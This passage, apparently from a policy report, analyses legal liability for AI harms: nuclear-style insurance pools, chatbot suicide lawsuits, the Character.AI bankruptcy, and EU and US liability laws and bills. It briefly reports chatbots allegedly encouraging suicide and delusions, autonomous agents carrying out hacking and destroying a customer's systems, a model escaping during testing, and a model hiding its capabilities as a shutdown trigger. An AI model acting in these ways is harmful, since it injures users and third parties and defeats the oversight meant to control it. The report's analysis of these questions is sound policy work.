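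Victims of a nuclear accident don't have to prove that anyone was careless, because the law makes the operator financially responsible whoever was at fault. But they may have to wait for their money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

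If a company with one reactor caused an accident that did $100 billion of damage, it would itself pay about $166 million into the victims' fund, less than 0.2% of the harm. The other owners would contribute about $15.6 billion, and victims would have to ask Congress for most of the rest. The company would also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason to avoid an accident but not to consider how many people live nearby.

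Without the law, though, the company would probably have gone bankrupt long before paying $100 billion. The cap therefore reduced its real exposure by less than it appears, and victims may receive more from the pool than the company could have paid. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics call the scheme an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it provides compensation more reliably and perhaps faster than ordinary lawsuits would.

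There is little experience to show whether the liability cap has made reactor operators less careful. Insurers had paid about $507 million in losses and expenses by 2024, including some $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The law also covers every large reactor, so nobody can compare protected operators with unprotected ones.

The pool does give operators a reason to watch each other. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this is why they created INPO, after Three Mile Island made them realise they were each other's insurers. The timing fits, but in 1979 the most an owner could owe for someone else's accident was $5 million per reactor. The fear of losing every plant was surely the bigger motive. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why operators keep supporting INPO, because their shares are now larger.

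A similar pool for AI would work much like the mutual insurer that Dattani proposes. Each company would have to contribute far more than reactor owners do, because six frontier developers owing $166 million each would raise only about $1 billion. Developers could also stay outside the pool more easily, since anyone with enough computing power can train a model, while a reactor owner needs a licence to operate in the American market. A developer that stayed outside could still cause an accident.

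Legislators would also have to decide who counts as the operator of an AI system. Price-Anderson puts all the liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Applying the same rule to AI would make the deployer pay for accidents and protect the developer. But nuclear operators are a few large companies that inspectors can visit and whose risks insurers can price, and AI developers fit that description much better than the thousands of businesses that use their models.

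## Court cases against AI developers

Victims of AI accidents have no compensation pool like the one for nuclear accidents, so they have to sue under ordinary law. Dozens of people have sued since 2024, mostly over conversations with chatbots. Apart from California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, the leading cases concern what an AI system wrote rather than what an agent did, so they offer limited guidance on losses like PocketOS's.

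| Case | Defendants | Main allegation | Main decision so far | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (October 2024) | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | A chatbot app's design led to a boy's suicide | Most claims could go ahead (May 2025) | Settled in January 2026 on secret terms |
| *Raine* (August 2025) | OpenAI and its chief executive | ChatGPT encouraged a boy's suicide | A judge will handle it together with similar suits | Pending |
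| Florida (June 2026) and eight other states (October 2026) | OpenAI | The company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not | None | Pending |
| German case on AI search summaries | Google | The summaries contained false statements | Google is liable (June 2026) | May not be final |
| Public Citizen and others (November 2026) | Five frontier developers | Building the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | None | Pending |

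Only the German court has found a developer liable. The other entries are allegations, or early rulings on whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support a legal claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before hearing any evidence.

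According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and messaged the character he loved, saying he could come home to her right away. The chatbot urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

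Garcia could rely on product liability only if the app was a product, and the defendants argued that it was a service. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, and that they had refused to do so when families blamed deaths on video games. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2022, because the claimant complained that the app had distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of age checks or the human mannerisms of its characters, but not where she objected to the ideas the characters expressed.

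In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and that design choices are themselves a form of expression. He also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks when the Constitution forbids the government from requiring them. That last argument became somewhat weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages.

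Goldman is right that the line between what a chatbot says and how it is designed is blurred, since the chatbot's final message also resulted from how the company had built it. An age check is an easier case because a court can assess it without reading any conversations.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without technology and specialised computing services that Google supplied. If that was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that any company that supplies a model for someone else's product could now be strictly liable for the result, but the ruling is narrower. Conway said it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use similar technology that Google had made public. Still, a developer that adapts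 its model closely to a customer's product has some reason to worry.

In 2021 Google cited its safety policies when it refused to release a chatbot model that the same two founders had helped to develop. Its staff had also warned that people might read too much into such a model's words. Conway held that these warnings could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. This is a real example of the disclosure problem that Ramakrishnan describes. Goldman points out that Google might have shown later in the case that the concerns had been addressed.

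Garcia settled with all the defendants in January 2026, before the case reached a later stage. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

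The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. The settlement is not an admission, because companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones to avoid an expensive and possibly embarrassing trial. The amount is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it was large enough to affect how other developers behave. The May 2025 ruling remains the most detailed American decision on the subject, but it is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other courts.

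### Who is speaking when a chatbot writes?

The defendants' second main argument in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment barred every claim because the app's users have a right to receive what its characters write. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Speech expresses an idea, and she drew on a Supreme Court justice's suggestion that when a company leaves a choice to a language model, perhaps no person has expressed one.

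Free-speech groups objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes Conway's analysis as cursory and notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The digital-rights group EFF argues that chatbot output reflects the choices of the people who build and use chatbots. It warns that if this output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

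A chatbot's sentences are probably speech, as the critics argue, but that would not decide these lawsuits. The law already holds people liable for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud, and a missing age check is not obviously speech.

A German court held Google liable for the AI summaries shown above its search results, on the grounds that they were the company's own words. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the facts themselves and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

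The Florida defendants avoided saying whose speech their chatbot produced. Goldman thinks this was deliberate, since a company that admits to being the publisher in one case may regret it in a defamation case. American companies have another reason to be careful, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. The law protects a search engine that links to a false article, but Schneier argues that an AI summary is more like a newspaper article, because the AI rewrites what it finds.

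Schneier calculated that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower. Most errors do no harm, but some are serious. Google's AI falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he has sued in Ontario. His case should be simpler to prove than Garcia's, because the false statement is itself the injury to his reputation. Schneier was unsure whether the German ruling would hold, and it would not bind an Ontario court anyway.

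### Raine v. OpenAI and the related suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

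OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had repeatedly told him to seek help, and that any harm came from his misuse of the product. It said he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards and by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raines' suit. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but it doesn't decide any of the cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by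 December there were 33 suits, including one by a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died.

The deaths linked to ChatGPT in these lawsuits include a homicide as well as users' suicides. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that followed. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second suit because the two overlapped. He refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but he ruled only on procedure,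 not on whether OpenAI was to blame.

Adams is the clearest example of a third party in these cases. Her estate's claim will test whether a developer has any legal responsibility to someone harmed by a conversation they had no part in.

### What the claimants have to prove

A claimant in a negligence case must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that controlling the app was enough to create a duty, but Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty on the broader ground that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and is in a position to control it, must take precautions. That reasoning would cover almost any developer that releases a chatbot to the public.

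Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to purely financial or emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This could help someone defrauded by an agent, for instance.

Foreseeability was not a serious obstacle for Garcia at this stage, because she could point to the warnings by Google's staff. OpenAI says that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable. But a court will probably ask whether the company could have foreseen that some distressed teenagers would talk to ChatGPT about suicide, which OpenAI would find hard to deny.

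The Raines have a strong example of a breach of the duty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the precaution already existed and extending it would have been a small burden, which matters under the Hand formula. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal person might harm them, while refusing to reproduce a song harms nobody.

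Claimants may not have to explain how the model works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is rarely as clear in a conversation, although a chatbot that helps a child plan a suicide may come close.

Causation looks like the hardest part to prove. A chat log can show what the model wrote just before a death, but not what the person would have done without it. Sewell's therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder after he started using the app. His mother could argue that the app had made him ill, while the defendants could argue that the illness explained his death. A failure-to-warn claim raises the same problem, because it requires that somebody would have acted on the warning. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known of the danger, and that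 was enough for her claim to proceed.

Causation may be easier to prove in some newer cases. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A medical expert can testify more confidently about the effect of reducing a drug than anyone can about the effect of a conversation. Causation is harder for Adams's estate to prove, because a deliberate killing by someone else often relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability unless they should have foreseen it.

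A developer's last defence is its contract with users, which may exclude children, forbid certain uses and tell users to rely on the answers at their own risk. These terms give less protection than they appear to, because children can usually withdraw from their contracts and courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for serious injury. They give even less protection against Adams's estate, since her son could not sign away her rights by accepting OpenAI's terms.

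### Suits by states and campaigners

A state can avoid some of these hurdles. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped people harm themselves. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

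A state that sues over misleading claims about safety generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. It can ask for penalties and an order to change the product without a bereaved family bringing the case. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states behind the eight October suits share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. The suits make essentially the same argument, so they shouldn't be counted as eight separate reasons to believe the allegations.

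Bernard and Hendrix also note that many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta, which settled in August. Social media cases are further along than chatbot cases and may indicate how the latter will develop. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) reports that YouTube reached a confidential settlement with a 15-year-old in June 2026, three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case. One verdict may therefore lead to many confidential settlements from which the public may learn little.

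In San Francisco on 12 November, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

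The suit is probably the least likely of these cases to succeed. Under California's unfair competition law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation may meet this condition if it had to spend resources responding to the practice, but that is a weak basis for halting an industry. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced and how much risk is too much.

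It is also the only one of them mainly about preventing a catastrophe. Ordinary lawsuits require a plaintiff who has already been harmed and can trace the harm to the defendant, so nobody can claim damages because a model made a pandemic slightly more likely. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how much harm AI does, or of which harms matter most.

### What happened when Character.AI went bankrupt

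Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company had also struggled to bring in revenue. The company was describing liabilities it might have to pay, so its failure is weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies.

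When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most private lawsuits against it are paused. People with claims then join its other creditors. Character Technologies listed more than 200 parties to notify in its bankruptcy. Lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first, along with the costs of the bankruptcy. Injured people normally share what is left with everyone else the company owes.

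There may not be much money for families with claims against Character.ai. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. The company said in December that the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. If $40 million of this remained after higher-ranking debts and was shared among $400 million of other valid claims, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000.

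In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders. *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) contrasts that sum with Disney's $20 million. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Later claimants usually cannot recover money that a company has already passed on to its investors, so a sale, like an accident, can leave a developer unable to pay a judgment.

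This makes Conway's decision to keep Google in the case more important than it first appeared. A bankruptcy doesn't normally pause claims against other defendants, so families who still have claims could pursue Google if they can prove that it shares responsibility.

The Character.AI app will probably survive its developer's bankruptcy. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) calls the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a mystery company. A court usually lets a buyer take a bankrupt company's assets free of old claims, so the new owner could run the same product without owing anything to the people it has already harmed. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The company has since said it will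 not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

Regulation has an advantage over liability here. Rules about how to run a chatbot apply to whoever owns it, whereas the debt to past victims stays with a company that can't pay it.

### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Character.AI made the largest documented change. It decided in October 2025 to stop users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters, as LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* notes. This was a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling. Other families had also sued by then, and the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit had helped attract that attention, so it probably contributed to the decision, but nobody can say how much.

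At least one improvement came before the lawsuit. According to Garcia's complaint, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. The rating changed after her son Sewell's death, but two months before she sued.

OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It hoped to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make it easier for users to reach emergency services, and it introduced parental controls the following month. The company is very unlikely to have worked out these plans in a day, so the lawsuit may have affected when it announced them more than their content.

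None of these changes followed a court judgment. If the lawsuits caused them, they did so through bad publicity, legal costs and the prospect of handing over internal documents, which the simplest economic models of liability leave out. That would be encouraging, since companies feel these pressures years before a court awards any damages. But the pressure depends on newspapers wanting to cover the story, as they do when a child dies, and they usually don't want to cover a security flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

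In one case, a court did order a safety measure. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and he had used it to harass her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented the company from restoring access. The order covered one user and lasted just over three weeks.

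## Laws and bills that assign responsibility

Legislatures can decide who is responsible for a whole class of harm before anyone sues, while a court order that keeps one ChatGPT account locked protects one woman. In Europe and the United States, legislators have mostly used this power to make developers plan for disasters and publish their plans, and have done much less to decide who pays the victims.

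### What is already law

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is liable | Fault standard | Penalty | Effect of following a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developers | Intentional or negligent breach of a duty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Following the EU Code of Practice helps to prove compliance |
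| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states must apply it from 9 December | Makers of defective products, including software | None, but the product must be defective | Compensation for the victim | Counts in the maker's favour without settling the case |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Breach of a duty | Up to $1m per violation | The developer must say how it uses international standards, but need not adopt any |
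| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Breach of a duty | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Breach of a duty | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Meeting a federal standard that the state recognises counts as compliance |

Enforcement has barely begun. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, but the Commission has not announced a fine. California, the only one of the three states whose law is in force, has sued over the Hugging Face intrusion, but no court appears to have fined a developer under SB 53.

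If a developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it $600 million, while a first fine in New York or Illinois could not exceed $1 million. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that the main state duties cover, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. The state laws probably work more through publicity and the evidence they create than through fines.

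All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can also fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so breaking the kind of promise companies made at Seoul can now carry a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February. California also cannot fine a company merely for ignoring the Hiroshima code or ISO/IEC 42001.

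Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes two opposite complaints about this requirement. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the law, pointed out that an auditor will check only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass and still release something dangerous. An agreed standard for the content of the frameworks would partly address both complaints.

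According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers can follow federal requirements instead of Illinois's own if the federal ones are at least as strict, and a state agency must list any that qualify. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that a developer that chooses the federal requirements but fails to meet them still breaks Illinois law.

None of these acts compensates victims. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under theirs, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Victims would have to sue for negligence or product liability, perhaps citing the company's published framework as evidence of what it considered careful. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists a separate California law, in force since January, that lets people sue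 if they are injured by a breach of its rules on companion chatbots.

Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers. Each company would normally pay only its own share, because the state largely abolished joint and several liability decades ago. Victims therefore bear the risk that one of the companies is bankrupt.

### Europe's new product rules and what they leave out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume whichever is hard to prove once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of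 use.

These rules would considerably help a European family in the Raines' position, because the directive covers death and recognised psychological injury. They apply only to products that go on sale after 9 December, but developers release models so often that the rules will soon cover most of the models people use.

A court has to consider safety rules when it decides whether a product was defective, so following them would help a developer but not protect it completely. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can affect the case more, because the court will presume a defect if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In most member states, a maker can also defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and developers of unpredictable models will surely try this.

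PocketOS could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't apply to a model that escapes during a test, because the developer hasn't yet put that model on the market. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue a careless company over some of the losses that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

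On 22 October the parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive those rules. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger: if it explodes in someone's house, the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison is a little out of date, because the Product Liability Directive already applies much the same rule to both chargers and AI. Her stronger proposal was for a new act to cover testing and development too.

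Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But parts of the Act are not yet in force, and Kokalari led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part. The Act also doesn't compensate anyone. A better argument against a new liability act is that Europe should first see how courts apply the Product Liability Directive, though that directive doesn't help businesses.

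### Bills that would make developers pay

Congress has not passed any of the federal bills in the next table. Those it hasn't passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would be liable | Fault standard | Penalty | Effect of following a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Product liability, partly based on reasonable care | Damages | No safe harbour |
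| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in autumn 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Negligence for developers, knowledge for operators | Criminal penalties and damages | Helps to show that safeguards were reasonable |
| CLAIM Act | Draft from October 2026 | Developers | Strict liability | Damages | Reasonable care is no defence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Announced in July 2026 | Developers with at least $500m in AI revenue | Breach of a duty or order | Up to $20m a day | No safe harbour |
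| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Text for states to adopt | Frontier developers only | Strict liability | Damages and civil penalties | No defence |
| Model bill on product liability | Text for states to adopt | Developers, distributors and deployers | Defect | Damages | Not a defence by itself |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Returned to committee in May 2026 | Frontier developers | Intent or recklessness, if the developer met the conditions | Ordinary damages if it lost protection | Complete protection from liability for the largest harms |

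The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, has the most detailed rules on developers and deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise the court would drop the deployer from the case, provided the developer could be sued and could pay.

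If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. Suppose a clinic uses a start-up's chatbot, a patient comes to harm, and the start-up goes bankrupt. The clinic would owe whatever the start-up would have owed, so the patient would not bear the loss. This would give clinics a reason to check that a supplier has money or insurance, but it would also favour large developers over small ones.

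The bill is weaker on careless deployers. A bank that gave an agent far more access than it needed would have neither modified nor misused the agent, so the bank would not be liable under the bill as long as the developer could pay. The bank might still be liable under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

Hawley's other bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the main US hacking law, which was written for human intruders. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

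Developers would therefore face a stricter test than the people who run their agents. That is defensible for civil damages, since developers can test for hacking skills before release, but "should have known" is a low standard for criminal liability. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. That threat might influence managers even at a company too poor to pay damages. It might also encourage them to keep suspicions about a model out of their emails, which would worsen the disclosure problem. The bill would probably not help PocketOS, which had given the agent access to its systems.

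Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further on civil liability. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. At least for ordinary damages, the draft is close to what Gabriel Weil has long argued for, so Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability apply to it too.

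Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. Grounds for an order would include ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or an attempt by a model to hide its capabilities. Because the last ground doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, the government could act before a disaster. The Act would not change the rules on compensation, but its fine of $20 million a day would be hard to ignore, since it would reach $600 million in a month. However, governments abroad already worry about how much control the US government has over models that their citizens use.

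The Future of Life Institute has drafted two bills for states to adopt. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, which courts seem unwilling to do on their own. Deployers would not be liable, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost of liability on to them.

The definition of a catastrophe is broader than the title suggests. It includes 100 deaths over twelve months, counted across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach that total through separate suicides, if the claimants could prove causation in each case. If the total were 99, the families would have to rely on ordinary law, and it is hard to see why their rights should depend on how many other deaths the company's models had caused that year.

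Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is more useful for everyday accidents. It would settle the old argument over whether a model is a product. Complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice would not defeat a claim by itself, so the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* would survive. Developers would also have to keep records of tests and incidents for six years, and if they couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the records would have hurt their case. This is a good partial answer to the disclosure problem because developers would no longer be safer keeping no records.

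### Illinois SB 3444 and the trouble with safe harbours

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a bill introduced in February 2026, would have treated catastrophes in almost the opposite way from the institute's bill. It applied to harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

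Under the bill, a developer would have been liable for such harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return for this protection, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill listed the topics for the protocol but set no minimum level of safety.

Suppose a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon that kills 150 people. The developer ran every test in its protocol, but the protocol lacked a cheap test that most careful developers would have included. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue that the developer should have run that test. Under SB 3444 they would lose, because leaving out the test was careless but not reckless.

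If the same weapon killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the bill would not apply, and the families could sue for negligence. At $10 million per life, the developer could owe $990 million for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. The bill is badly designed because it removes the developer's financial incentive to prevent harm just when the harm becomes catastrophic.

The bill also allowed a developer to qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, if it had a similar protocol of its own. This is one of the few attempts by an American legislator to give an international standard direct legal force. But the text did not clearly require the developer to meet the requirements, only to agree to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU code, so they might have gained protection without doing anything new.

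Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. That is a better reason for the reporting duties than for the protection from lawsuits. The best argument for the protection is that a developer shouldn't face ruin because a terrorist misused a useful product, especially if no insurer will cover the risk. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power, but the Price-Anderson Act gives victims a compensation fund in exchange, whereas SB 3444 offered them nothing.

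Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", though the bill would have protected Anthropic too. It supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required a safety plan and, according to Munis, made developers liable for serious harm to children. The law professor Anat Lior thought that SB 3444 demanded very little of developers, because it would be hard to prove that a company had caused an AI disaster on purpose. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

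SB 3444 never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), another bill before the legislature, would have made developers liable for defective AI. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, was also the Senate sponsor of SB 315, the bill that passed. Illinois therefore regulated developers without protecting them from lawsuits or making those lawsuits easier to win.

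OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. This looks like a real change of position, because SB 3444 would have excused a careful or merely careless developer for an autonomous cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI has given up little so far. The fines under SB 315 are small, and Altman's framework is only a suggestion, which could still come to include a cap or a safe harbour.

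A better safe harbour would cap the developer's liability, as Kierans and colleagues propose, and apply only if an independent auditor confirmed that the developer had met the standard. Victims would also need another source of compensation, such as compulsory insurance. Developers would find this much less attractive than SB 3444.

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The US administration rejects special protection for developers, but it doesn't want many new rules for them either. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's work on AI, agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that existing liability laws would be more effective. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent accuses developers of warning about extinction while asking the government for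 a "liability shield". The best-documented request from that month was for an antitrust waiver, which would still have let accident victims sue.

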